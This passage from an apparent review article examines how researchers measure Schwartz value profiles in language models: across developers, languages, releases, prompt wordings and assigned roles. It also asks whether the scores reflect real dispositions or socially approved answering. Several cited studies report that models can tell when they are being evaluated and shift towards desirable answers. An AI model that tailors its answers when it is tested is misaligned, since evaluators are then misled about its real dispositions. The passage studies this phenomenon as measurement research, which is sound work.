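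Size may explain part of the developer effect. The Tencent, Alibaba and Meta models in the table are small models that anyone can download, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models are commercial products. Han and colleagues found clearer preferences in larger models, and a model with weak preferences could be closer to an average profile. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (2026) found that the way values rise and fall together is more similar among large models from different families than among small models from the same family.

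The distances also put limits on how far the models are from one another. If two models are at distances $a$ and $b$ from the human average, the distance $d$ between them must satisfy

$$|a-b| \le d \le a+b$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the human average and Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.608 from it, so the two models are at least 0.90 apart. That is well above the average distance between two people and more than Opus's distance from the human average. For these two models, the difference between developers matters at least as much as any shared departure from people. GPT-5 (0.974) and DeepSeek's chat model (0.920) could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.89 apart, so they could have almost the same profile or depart from people in opposite directions.

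*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* reports PVQ-RR scores for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro answering under assigned names. On power, GPT-4 scored about 1.35 points below the human median and Gemini about 1.67 below, so the models differed from each other by only about 0.3 points, much less than either differed from people. On self-direction, only Gemini scored well above people, and GPT-4 was far closer to people than to Gemini. How much of a model's difference from people is shared across developers therefore depends on the value.

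Standard questionnaires may hide some differences between developers. *AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) argues that outdated or generic questions capture only the values that models share. The PVQ is open to this criticism because it cannot distinguish between models that give the top rating to nearly every portrait about equality or kindness.

A Q-sort prevents respondents from rating every statement as highly important by making them sort the statements in order of importance. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) used this method and found significant differences between model families. The results also depended on the prompts, so forcing an order does not remove the problem of wording.

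A survey not based on Schwartz's theory also gives mixed results. The investor Tunguz describes a test in which *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey. Most favoured self-expression over basic collective needs, but they were surprisingly far apart. The American model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 Flash were next to each other at the far end of self-expression.

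Some of the differences probably arise in chat tuning. *Do LLMs Have Values?* compared base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning always moved the average profile, but the direction varied by model family. Qwen models moved almost straight towards the human average. Early Llama models moved in a quite different direction, and Llama 3.1's direction differed somewhat less. This suggests that a developer's training methods affect the profile, although the comparison doesn't identify which methods or data were responsible.

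Zhang and Han's *Do AI Models Have Values?* (2026) is better designed for comparing developers on Schwartz's own items. According to *GYROval*, they gave the full 57-item SVS to 30 models from ten developers and collected more than 50,000 observations. Six of the models answered in Chinese as well as English. If each observation is one rating, that comes to about 24 complete questionnaires per model in each language.

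This design averages three models per developer, so it can test whether models from the same company resemble one another more than models from different companies do. The number of observations matters less for this test because repeated runs do not add models.

The description of the study in *GYROval* includes one result, a correlation of 0.67 between a "persona vector" and contrasts in the SVS scores. A persona vector is usually a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with a character trait. The correlation is evidence about whether the answers are linked to something inside a model, but it can't be used to rank the developers.

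### Asking in another language

If researchers test an American model in English and a Chinese model in Chinese, any difference could come from the training or from the translation. Zhang and Han tested six models in both languages, so the effect of language can be separated from the effect of training.

*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) concluded that the cultural values models expressed differed mainly with the language of the question and the size of the model. More recent results show a smaller effect of language. When Haslett and colleagues asked their questions in Chinese, the models' answers still resembled Americans' more than Chinese people's, and the lean toward American answers shrank only slightly.

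*GYROval* offers a more detailed test. Each question gives a model two reasonable courses of action, and the model's score is the share of its choices that favour personal freedom over obedience, or a secular outlook over a religious one. These scores do not measure Schwartz's values. Eleven models answered the same questions in English and Russian.

| Measure | Obedience or freedom | Religious or secular |
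|---|---|---|
| Models that moved towards freedom or secularism in Russian | 10 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Average size of the change | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| Rank correlation between the English and Russian orders of the models | 0.90 | 0.79 |

These changes are small on a scale from 0 to 1. The 20 models' scores in the English test ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, a spread about eight to ten times the average effect of switching language. The models' ranking was therefore fairly stable, although models with similar scores could swap places.

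The changes did not follow the developers' nationality either. The four largest were in two Russian models, GigaChat 2 Max and GigaChat 2 Pro, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 Max. The models from Yandex, another Russian developer, changed little. Most models moved slightly towards freedom when the language changed from English to Russian, though they should have become more traditional if models simply reflected the culture of the language they were using.

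The number of statistically significant differences depends on what counts as a separate piece of evidence. After correction for multiple tests, 11 of the 22 comparisons are significant if each model's roughly 3,200 responses on each of the two scales count as independent, but none are if each scenario counts as one piece of evidence. The stricter analysis is more appropriate for a claim about language in general, because all the answers to a translated scenario are affected by any quirk in its translation.

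The PVQ may not be as stable across languages as the new scenarios. The same research team had earlier found that changing the language could matter more than changing the model in a test that asked directly about attitudes, without scenarios. They think the detail in the new scenarios made the models less sensitive to language. A PVQ portrait is only a sentence or two long, so answers to it may vary with language more as they did in the earlier test.

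### Successive releases

*Do LLMs Have Values?* tests older and newer models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families in the same way, which makes generations easier to compare. In its maps, each model's answers cluster more tightly in newer models, most clearly from GPT-2 (2019) through GPT-4o to GPT-5. The researchers conclude that successive releases answer more consistently, while their average profiles keep changing.

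The first part of this conclusion is less certain for chat-tuned models, because GPT-2 and the original Llama are base models. The same study compared tuned and untuned versions of Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and found that chat tuning by itself makes the clouds smaller. Some of the apparent difference between generations therefore comes from chat tuning.

Chat-tuned GPT models did not become steadily more consistent in the study. In the next table, a smaller spread means a model's answers varied less between situations.

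| Model | Spread of its answers | Distance from the human average | Three highest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.099 | 1.08 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.95 | Stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.03 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.97 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |

GPT-5's answers vary the most of the four. The two Claude 4.6 models are newer still, and their spreads of 0.453 and 0.480 are about three times GPT-5's. The comparison between commercial and open models also doesn't support a simple link between capability and consistency. The researchers describe advanced commercial models as the more concentrated group, but report an average spread of 0.159 for them and 0.110 for the open models.

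A model could answer consistently because it has a stable preference or because it largely ignores the situation, so a small spread doesn't necessarily mean firmer values. Newer models that follow the details of a prompt more closely could show a larger spread for that reason alone.

The second part of the conclusion, that the average profile keeps changing, has better support. The gap between the model and human profiles narrowed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, widened with GPT-4.1 and narrowed again with GPT-5. The second and third highest values also changed from release to release. Stimulation ranked highest in every release, probably because of how survey questions were matched to values.

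These changes are smaller than the difference between two models of the same generation. GPT-4o-mini is 1.14 from the human average and GPT-4o is 0.95, a gap of 0.19. The largest gap between any two of the four models in the table is 0.13. A researcher who compared the small version of one release with the full version of the next could easily mistake an effect of size for a change over time.

A single pair of releases is a poor guide to a model family. The distance from people fell from 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.76 for Qwen 3 8B, but it rose slightly between the smaller models, from 0.70 for Qwen 2.5 3B to 0.75 for Qwen 3 4B.

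Most of these models date from before 2026, and none of the studies discussed here reports a Schwartz profile for a model released late that year. Wightman and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in their European comparison but did not publish the models' value rankings. So the recurring profile is well documented in earlier chat models but only expected in the latest ones.

### Why the published scores do not form a trend

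Several studies tested OpenAI's models, but comparing their results by release date doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because the studies differ in other ways too. The next table lists these differences.

| Study | OpenAI models | Questions | What the prompt asked | Form of the published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | PVQ-RR | How well each portrait matches the style the creators intended | Differences from human medians |
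| *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* | GPT-4 | PVQ-RR | How much each person is like the model, in some runs under an assigned name | Centred scores |
| Hyland and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | PVQ-RR | The same portraits in five formats | Average ratings from 0 to 5 |
| Segerer | GPT-4o | PVQ-40 | How much each person is like the model | Uncentred ratings for four higher-order values |
| *Do LLMs Have Values?* | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 | 242 World Values Survey questions | Survey answers in 625 situations | Scores from 0 to 1 |

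Suppose one study gives an old model test A and a later study gives a new model test B. The difference between their scores on a value, $c$, has two parts:

$$c_{\text{new},B}-c_{\text{old},A}=(c_{\text{new},B}-c_{\text{old},B})+(c_{\text{old},B}-c_{\text{old},A})$$

If an old model was scored on test A and a new model on test B, the difference between their scores combines the change between models with the effect of switching tests. A trend should measure only the change between models, and separating it from the test effect requires the old model's score on test B.

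Comparing models on different tests can create an apparent trend between generations. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both rank stimulation first on the World Values Survey questions, but GPT-4o-mini ranks it in the lower half on most formats of the PVQ-RR. Comparing GPT-4o-mini's PVQ-RR results with GPT-5's World Values Survey result would therefore suggest that OpenAI's models came to value excitement much more, when the difference comes from the change of test.

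Song and colleagues compared the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 and found that even switching between these two versions of the same questionnaire affects models differently. A researcher therefore cannot measure the effect once and subtract it from every model's scores.

Prompts and settings also make models harder to compare. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues used the public chat products, whose developers can add hidden instructions and update the model without changing its name. Newer models also often write out their reasoning before answering. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, reasoning raised hedonism by an average of 0.056 and achievement by 0.047 on the scale from 0 to 1. In *GYROval*, by contrast, models made the same choice with and without reasoning in 90% to 97% of cases. A comparison across generations should still keep the reasoning setting the same, or test each model both ways if possible.

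A proper comparison would give old and new models the same items in the same language, with the same instructions, order and answer scale. It would identify each model by its exact version, compare full-sized models with other full-sized models, and handle refusals and missing ratings the same way for every model. Testing several prompt wordings would show whether models differ more between generations than between wordings. Publishing the uncentred ratings as well would help distinguish a changed profile from a general tendency to agree more.

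A study comparing developers and generations would also need several models from each, because repeated runs of one model don't show how much models from the same developer or generation vary. Zhang and Han's 30 models would be a useful starting point if researchers gave later releases the same SVS under the same conditions.

Anyone who has kept a downloadable model from 2023 can give it a questionnaire written in 2026, whereas survey researchers can't go back to find out how people would have answered it in 2023. Commercial models can be retested this way only while the developer keeps the old version available.

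## How far does the profile change with the prompt, the format or an assigned role?

Rewording a questionnaire, or preceding it with a chat about chess, can move a value two or three places in a chat-tuned model's ranking. These changes rarely move power off the bottom or benevolence out of the top group. An assigned role can change the profile much more, because the model then answers as a character.

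### Random variation and systematic shifts

When a model answers the same prompt twice, any difference between the two profiles is random, and averaging over enough runs removes it. But a new wording can shift a score in the same direction in every run, and averaging over more runs with that wording only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted score.

Suppose a researcher gives a model $W$ wordings of a questionnaire and runs each one $R$ times. If a value's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$ between wordings and $\sigma_r$ between runs of one wording, the standard error of its overall average is

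$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}}$$

For example, if $\sigma_w$ were 0.3 and $\sigma_r$ were 0.2, the error would be 0.30 with a hundred runs of one wording, but 0.14 with the same number of runs split evenly across five wordings. *GYROval* cites a fitted model of this kind in which going from one run to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces random variation in the answers but not systematic variation. It can also turn uncertainty into a fixed error, with a model that slightly favours 5 over 6 answering 5 every time. Answers can still differ between runs, though, and *GYROval* cites a test in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

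On ordinary rating scales, a model's answers seem to vary only modestly at random between runs. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times in each of two languages. Repeated runs of one model were much more alike than runs of different models. None of the questionnaires measures Schwartz's values, but their rating format is similar to that of questionnaires that do.

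### Wording, answer order and item order

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that changing a question in a way that doesn't affect its meaning should not drastically change a model's answer. But rewording a question often changes its meaning a little.

*Knowing But Not Doing* used five PVQ-40 prompts, made by having five language models revise a prompt for clarity. Ten American and Chinese models each answered every version ten times, with the portraits in a new random order each time. One version asks how closely a portrait matches the model's own "personality" or "inclinations", while another asks how well it aligns with the model's approach. The label "somewhat" also stands for 4 in the first version and 3 in the second, so a model that chose that word both times would score one point lower on the second.

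Across these versions, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of a value's score averaged 9.3%, compared with 2.5% on multiple-choice dilemmas. If the 9.3% refers to uncentred ratings, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.37 points for a value with an average rating of 4. Centring would remove any part of this variation that shifted all ten values equally.

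Answer order matters because models can favour an option for its position or letter. *GYROval* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same answer position up to 92% of the time. When Chetvergov and colleagues had open models choose between two responses, order had a significant effect in all 18 configurations with enough usable data. Ten chose the first response more often, and eight the second. The most skewed configuration chose the first about 66% of the time.

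On a rating scale, a constant bias of this sort cannot reorder the values. Suppose a model picks the first option with probability $b$ regardless of the portrait, and otherwise gives the rating $r$. Its expected rating is

$$(1-b)\,r+6b \quad\text{or}\quad (1-b)\,r+b$$

depending on whether the scale starts at "very much like me" (6) or "not like me at all" (1). Either way, the gap between two values shrinks by the same factor, $1-b$. With $b=0.2$, a two-point lead becomes 1.6 points.

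The ranking of values changes only if the bias is stronger for some items than others. For example, a model might choose the first option mainly when it has no clear preference. Values it neither clearly favours nor rejects would then score higher with one answer order and lower with the other, while power stayed low in both. Averaging the scores from the two orders, as Song and colleagues did, cancels this difference but still moves those values towards the middle of the scale.

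For some models, the order of the items matters when the model can see its earlier answers. *CAPE* (2025) tested this with a personality questionnaire, presenting the items in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave stable profiles. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B did not, especially when the items were grouped by trait. If the PVQ works similarly, grouping the three power portraits could let the first rating determine the other two, so that power's score rested on one answer.

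Separate prompts prevent this but can produce large shifts of their own, as they did in GPT-4o-mini's score for societal security.

### A chat before the questionnaire

Reading an article about reggae should not much change a person's answers to a values questionnaire. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They put either encyclopedia paragraphs about music genres or a short conversation on an unrelated topic before the PVQ items, or rewrote the items as computer code and other text formats.

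The conversation topic and the text format each significantly changed the scores for all ten values, and the music paragraphs significantly changed all but power. Writing the questions as C++ code instead of a chat lowered the scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction, the values that usually lead the profile. However, the test treated 50 random answer orders as 50 observations, so even small shifts could be statistically significant.

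*Stick to your role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), the founding study of how stable such rankings are, compared 21 models from six families, including both base and chat-tuned versions. Each model first talked about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with a second copy of itself, which played a human user. These conversations usually had three generated messages. The model then answered each PVQ-40 portrait in a separate continuation of the conversation, with the answer options in random order.

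For models without an assigned role, the researchers measured ipsative stability, or how well one respondent's own ranking of values holds up. They calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between a model's value scores after each pair of topics, then averaged the results. Ignoring ties, an average correlation of $\rho$ across ten values corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of

$$\sqrt{16.5\,(1-\rho)}$$

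places in a value's rank. The table applies this to some of the models and to the two human studies that Kovač and colleagues use for comparison.

| Respondent | Ipsative stability | Typical change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.84 | 1.6 places |
| Qwen 72B (base model) | 0.73 | 2.1 places |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.62 | 2.5 places |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.48 | 2.9 places |
| Llama 2 70B, chat-tuned | 0.47 | 3.0 places |
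| Llama 2 70B, base model | 0.17 | 3.7 places |
| *People, from age 10 to 12* | *0.66* | *2.4 places* |
| *People, from age 20 to 28* | *0.59* | *2.6 places* |
| *Unrelated rankings* | *0* | *4.1 places* |

Even in the most stable model, values typically moved by more than one and a half places in the ranking. These figures include chance differences between the generated conversations, so the effect of the topic alone may be smaller. Every tuned model was more stable than its base version, which is another reason to treat the recurring profile as a feature of chat-tuned models. Longer conversations, of up to 43 messages, did not reduce ipsative stability in the models tested.

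The human figures come from studies that followed children for two years and young adults for eight, so they include real changes in what people cared about as they grew up. The models had only a few messages about chess or grammar between tests. A model that scores below the human figures is therefore clearly unstable, which is the only conclusion Kovač and colleagues draw. A score above them doesn't show that a model's values are as stable as a person's.

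A fairer comparison would test people twice in one sitting, with an unrelated conversation in between. *Knowing But Not Doing* did roughly this when it showed 47 Americans a few of its four-option dilemmas twice in one session, with the options reordered. They chose the same action 69% of the time, so people are not perfectly consistent over an hour or two either.

### Assigned roles

Kovač and colleagues also had the models play 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction and 50 real people. For these roles they measured rank-order stability, which is how well the roles keep their order on a value when the topic of conversation changes. If stability is high and Gandalf scores above another wizard on benevolence after a chat about poetry, he should also score higher after one about chess.

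Mixtral 8x7B Instruct was again the most stable, scoring 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen 72B scored 0.24 and 0.46, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.15 and 0.20 for the fictional characters. All the models scored below the human figures of 0.57 for the children and 0.66 for the young adults.

In longer conversations, Mixtral's rank-order stability on the fictional characters dropped from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, while its ipsative stability stayed high. This can happen if every character drifts towards the same neutral profile, since each character's ranking of values then holds steady while the differences between characters disappear. Kovač and colleagues found evidence of this drift, though they tested longer role-play with only one model and one random seed. A researcher who assigns a role at the start of a long chat may end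 up measuring the model's default profile.

Newer models keep to their roles much better. The same research group, the Flowers Team, tests 31 models on a harder version of the task in its *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*. This version uses 50 new characters, gives each one a different topic within most contexts, and includes Reddit posts that make some conversations far longer.

| Model | Rank-order stability |
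|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.28 |
| Phi-4 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 |

Mixtral, the best model of 2024, is now near the bottom, so the improvement comes from the models rather than an easier test. Fourteen of the 31 models score above 0.66, the higher of the two human figures, although the objection to that comparison still applies. The leaderboard does not cover ipsative stability, so it does not show whether newer models' default profiles are also steadier.

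High rank-order stability means that a role has a strong and repeatable effect on the answers. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* used personas, persuasion, direct instruction and three other methods to try to change the value rankings of eight models, and the larger models' rankings were much easier to change. This is consistent with high stability, because a model that follows instructions well should be both easier to redirect and better at staying in character. The paper's list includes privacy and respect, so the result does not carry over exactly to Schwartz's ten values.

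A role can also change how the values relate to one another. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* found that standard prompts did not produce human-like correlations between values, but that prompts assigning the model a favoured value came much closer. Because neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to rise together, assigning one value can shift several others.

Some values may be easier to shift than others. When *Do LLMs Have Values?* put models in situations with different levels of economic and social pressure, self-enhancement and openness to change shifted most, while self-transcendence and conservation were more stable. This would help to explain why benevolence, a self-transcendence value, is so steady. But the evidence is weak because the study's matching of survey questions to values is doubtful. The finding also doesn't fit with power, a self-enhancement value, steadily ranking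 last on the PVQ.

Profiles collected under a name, or with Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' question about the creators' intentions, therefore may not match a model's default answers.

### Ratings against forced ranking

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* used a Q-sort of 140 moral statements, which, unlike a rating scale, limits how many statements can get the top score. The statements went into nine columns of fixed size, from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest). Each end column held eight statements and the middle one held 28. Thirty-five people sorted the statements on a screen. Twelve models each listed all 140 in order of priority, and a program divided each list into the same columns.

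Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures. The table gives the average rank correlation between repeated runs for half of the models.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.1 ranked the statements quite differently across runs of an identical prompt, even at temperature zero. Qwen3 32B produced the same order every time, but this doesn't necessarily show firm priorities. A model that copied out the statements in the order it received them would be just as consistent, and its list would pass the study's validity checks, which look for missing, repeated or invalid items.

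The effect of wording on GPT-5.1 was larger than its random variation can explain. The researchers averaged three runs for each wording and compared the averages. If the wording made no difference, the run-to-run correlation $r$ of 0.48 implies that two such averages should correlate at about

$$\frac{3r}{1+2r}=\frac{3\times 0.48}{1+2\times 0.48}\approx 0.73$$

The actual correlations were 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at 0.7. The test was small and covered one model, but it separates the two kinds of variation more clearly than most studies do.

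Forced ranking is probably so sensitive because most of the statements are easy to endorse. A model has to rank one above another even when it has almost no preference, and a slight change in the prompt can then reverse their order. Ratings, by contrast, leave the favourites tied at the top of the scale.

The Q-sort also cannot produce a ranking of Schwartz's ten values, because it covers them so unevenly. Of the 140 statements, 56 mainly express universalism and 26 benevolence, but only two express power, one hedonism and none stimulation. The positive columns have 56 places, so a model that put every universalism statement there would have no room left for benevolence statements.

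Placing a statement low also doesn't mean rejecting it. In the typical sort of the largest group of human participants, six of the eight statements in the lowest column express universalism, including the statement that protecting civil liberties is a core task of any just society.

Chetvergov and colleagues compared ratings and choices more directly, using the same responses for both. In the median configuration, the model later chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. The median rank correlation between the value profiles from ratings and from choices was also 0.73, which corresponds to a value typically moving about two places in the ranking. Song and colleagues found a similar average difference between two versions of the PVQ.

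### Which features survive

The same values tend to stay at the top and bottom of the ranking under most changes of wording and format. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, scores averaged over five wordings consistently put self-direction, universalism and benevolence first for the ten models, with low scores for power, achievement and tradition. The profiles of most pairs of models correlated above 0.85, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with the others averaged only 0.70. GPT-4o-mini ranked power last and benevolence first or second in all five of Hyland and colleagues' formats.

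A rough calculation shows why the highest and lowest values stay in place when the wording changes, while the finer order does not. It uses the gaps between values in the open models' PVQ-40 scores and assumes that a change of wording shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points.

| Usual order | Gap in centred scores | Chance that one wording reverses it |
|---|---|---|
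| Benevolence above power | 2.34 | Almost none |
| Conformity above power | 1.00 | 3% |
| Benevolence above hedonism | 0.45 | 20% |
| Self-direction above benevolence | 0.14 | 40% |

The percentages are only a guide because the gaps and the standard deviation come from different models. They are also calculated as if the whole 0.37 affected the ranking, although centring would remove some of it. Even so, one prompt is not enough to decide which of the top three values ranks first.

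Small differences between models are unreliable when the models answered different prompts. Comparisons may be more reliable when every model answers the same prompts. *GYROval* found that the models' ranking remained stable even when changes in framing moved their scores by more than 20% of the scale, but its scales do not measure Schwartz's values.

The broad division can also fail. Under a plain prompt, GPT-4's ranking barely resembled the human one, and a model assigned a ruthless character would plausibly rate power highly.

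### What a study needs to report

For other researchers to compare a profile with their own, a study should report:

- the exact model version, the date of testing, and any system instructions or reasoning setting;
- the questionnaire, its language and the gender of its portraits;
- the full prompt, including whom "you" refers to, any assigned role and any conversation before the first item;
- the answer labels and their order, and whether the model saw the scale in both directions;
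- whether the items came separately or together, in what order, and whether earlier answers remained visible;
- the temperature and the rule for turning a reply into a rating;
- the number of wordings and of runs per wording, with the variation between wordings separate from the variation between runs;
- the number of valid answers to each item;
- the uncentred rating for each item, so that others can recalculate the profile.

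The number of valid answers matters because a value's score can rest on very few of them. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the share of items without a usable answer ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2. For their main comparisons across four sets of situations, Chetvergov and colleagues required at least 80% valid answers in every set. A similar minimum for each of the ten values would prevent a low power score from being based on the only power portrait a model rated.

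## Do the scores reflect values or socially approved answering?

The scores probably reflect both values and socially approved answering. Chat-tuned models can usually identify what a questionnaire item measures, and their questionnaire rankings agree poorly with the values in the text they write. Yet benevolence tends to stay high and power low when the same models choose between actions or give advice. Existing experiments cannot show whether this pattern comes from a steady concern for others or from a habit of giving answers people would approve of.

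When people hold a value, they endorse it and it guides what they do. The nearest equivalent that researchers can test in a model is a disposition, a steady tendency to favour some outcomes over others across different tasks, including tasks that never mention values.

### Four explanations

The human-text explanation is that models reproduce the ranking most common in the writing they learned from, which would resemble the one Schwartz and Bardi found across nations. The assistant-training explanation is that chat tuning instils concern for others and a dislike of dominance. The approved-answer explanation is that a model recognises what a portrait measures and gives the rating people would approve of. The poor-fit explanation, which covers only the bottom of the ranking, is that a system with no money, family, body or religion has little reason to call a portrait about such things "like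 me", so the values those portraits measure score low.

| Explanation | Base models | Items that hide what they measure | Advice and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Already show the profile | Same ranking | Values rank much as they do for people |
| Assistant training | Show it weakly or not at all | Same ranking | Concern for others high, dominance low |
| Approved answers | Show it less, if tuning teaches what users approve of | Ranking weakens or changes | Profile appears mainly where one option is clearly more approved |
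| Poor fit | Low scores only if they answer as an AI | Low scores remain if the subject stays the same | Low values recover when the question is about a person's life |

More than one explanation can be true, and different values may need different ones.

### Can models tell what an item measures?

Song and colleagues showed models an item and the definition of a value, and asked whether the item measured that value. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect recognition. The average was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.72 for the PVQ-21, but only 0.09 for the everyday questions and answers in *Value Portrait*. Models can also match values to actions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, four models averaged 88.7% correct when asked to pick which of four actions best served a named value.

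Recognition allows a model to tailor its answers, but it doesn't show that the model does so. To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote the PVQ-40 portraits to make the values less obvious, then measured how much of the variation in a model's ratings the value labels explained. Random labels would explain 23%. The real labels explained 53% with the original wording and 43% with the new wording, so the excess over chance fell by about a third. The drop occurred in five of eight models and was not statistically significant (p = .078).

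The rewriting was also only partly successful, as the models' F1 fell just from 0.70 to 0.63. The remaining structure could therefore come from stable dispositions or from recognition that the new wording failed to prevent. The measure also tests consistency rather than the order of the values, so a model that consistently put power first would score as well as one that consistently put it last.

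Han and colleagues' ratings of the *Value Portrait* answers offer a better test of the ranking. Models can barely identify the values linked to those answers, yet most of the 44 models still scored high on benevolence and low on power. So they don't need to identify a Schwartz value to produce these parts of the profile. They may still be able to tell kind answers from selfish ones, which is enough to pick the socially approved one.

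### Approved answers on personality tests

The most direct research on socially desirable answering in models uses personality tests. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied how many questions a model saw and found that models can infer when someone is evaluating them. Their answers leaned towards the socially desirable ends of the traits.

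If the Schwartz profile depended on the model seeing a long test, it should weaken when each portrait comes in a separate prompt. When Hyland and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini this way, the profile weakened only partly. Self-direction dropped, but universalism and benevolence remained the top two values and power stayed last. This doesn't rule out socially approved answering, because a single portrait is still easy to recognise as a test item.

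Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can move towards approval on request. Nine models played 50 invented people with known personality scores. They completed each questionnaire twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the size of the effect is

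$$d=\frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average shift towards the desirable end and $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the shifts across the invented people.

The effect was consistently large on ordinary rating scales. Okada and colleagues then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair measured different traits and differed by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale of social desirability. The models had to say which statement fitted better and by how much. This format greatly reduced the effect, and the answers still largely recovered the invented people's personalities.

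The experiment shows that rating scales make it easy for models to give socially approved answers, but not how much they do so without being instructed to. The models answered as invented people with faults, so their answers had room to improve when they were asked to make a good impression. A model answering as itself might barely change its answers, either because its disposition already matches what people approve of or because it was already giving approved answers regardless of its disposition.

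### Response bias, and whether centring removes it

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) make a different objection in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They tested 56 chat-tuned models on personality and risk preference, not on Schwartz values, and attribute most of the differences between models to response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content.

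Their method relies on items that point in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who simply tends to agree will endorse both. If $\rho$ is the correlation across respondents between the average ratings of the two kinds of item, the share of variation due to bias is

$$\pi_b=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, which gives bias shares of 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five personality traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

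Centring answers much of this objection. Every PVQ portrait describes someone who holds the value being measured, so a bias towards one end of the scale shifts all ten values equally, and centring removes it. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every personality item. A model that did this on the PVQ would score zero on all ten values after centring, so answering this way can't produce a profile with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom.

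Centring removes only the average bias, so it fails if the bias varies from value to value. The bias might vary, since Meyer and colleagues found larger biases on risk measures than on personality measures. But the bias was most stable within a single inventory, and the PVQ is one inventory with one answer format.

The result also does not transfer directly to the recurring profile, because the 81–90% figure describes how models differ from one another and the profile is what they have in common. If all 56 models preferred kindness to dominance by the same amount, that preference would contribute nothing to the differences between them. The objection is more serious for claims that one developer's model values something more than another's, especially when those claims rest on uncentred scores.

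Response bias in this sense is also different from socially approved answering. Meyer and colleagues point out that a model giving socially approved answers would score as highly agreeable and not at all neurotic, and their method would count that pattern as a trait rather than as response bias. The models they tested clustered near the middle of each trait. This is evidence against strong socially approved answering on that test, but many of the models were small, and each item came in a new conversation, so the models had less evidence that they were being tested.

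### What models write

The approved-answer explanation gains more support from comparisons between ratings and written text. Song and colleagues calculated how likely eight open models were to write each *Value Portrait* answer. The score for value $v$ is

$$\frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{s\in S_v}\frac{1}{|R_{v,s}|}\sum_{r\in R_{v,s}}\log P(r\mid s)$$

where $S_v$ is the set of situations with at least one answer linked to the value, $R_{v,s}$ is the set of those answers in situation $s$, and $P(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $r$.

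The ranking from these scores correlated with the PVQ-40 ranking at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.74 between the two versions of the PVQ. The correlation for individual models ranged from −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B. In all eight models, hedonism fell and power rose relative to the PVQ-40. Random error in the new measure could explain the rise in power, because a value at the bottom of the PVQ-40 ranking can only move up.

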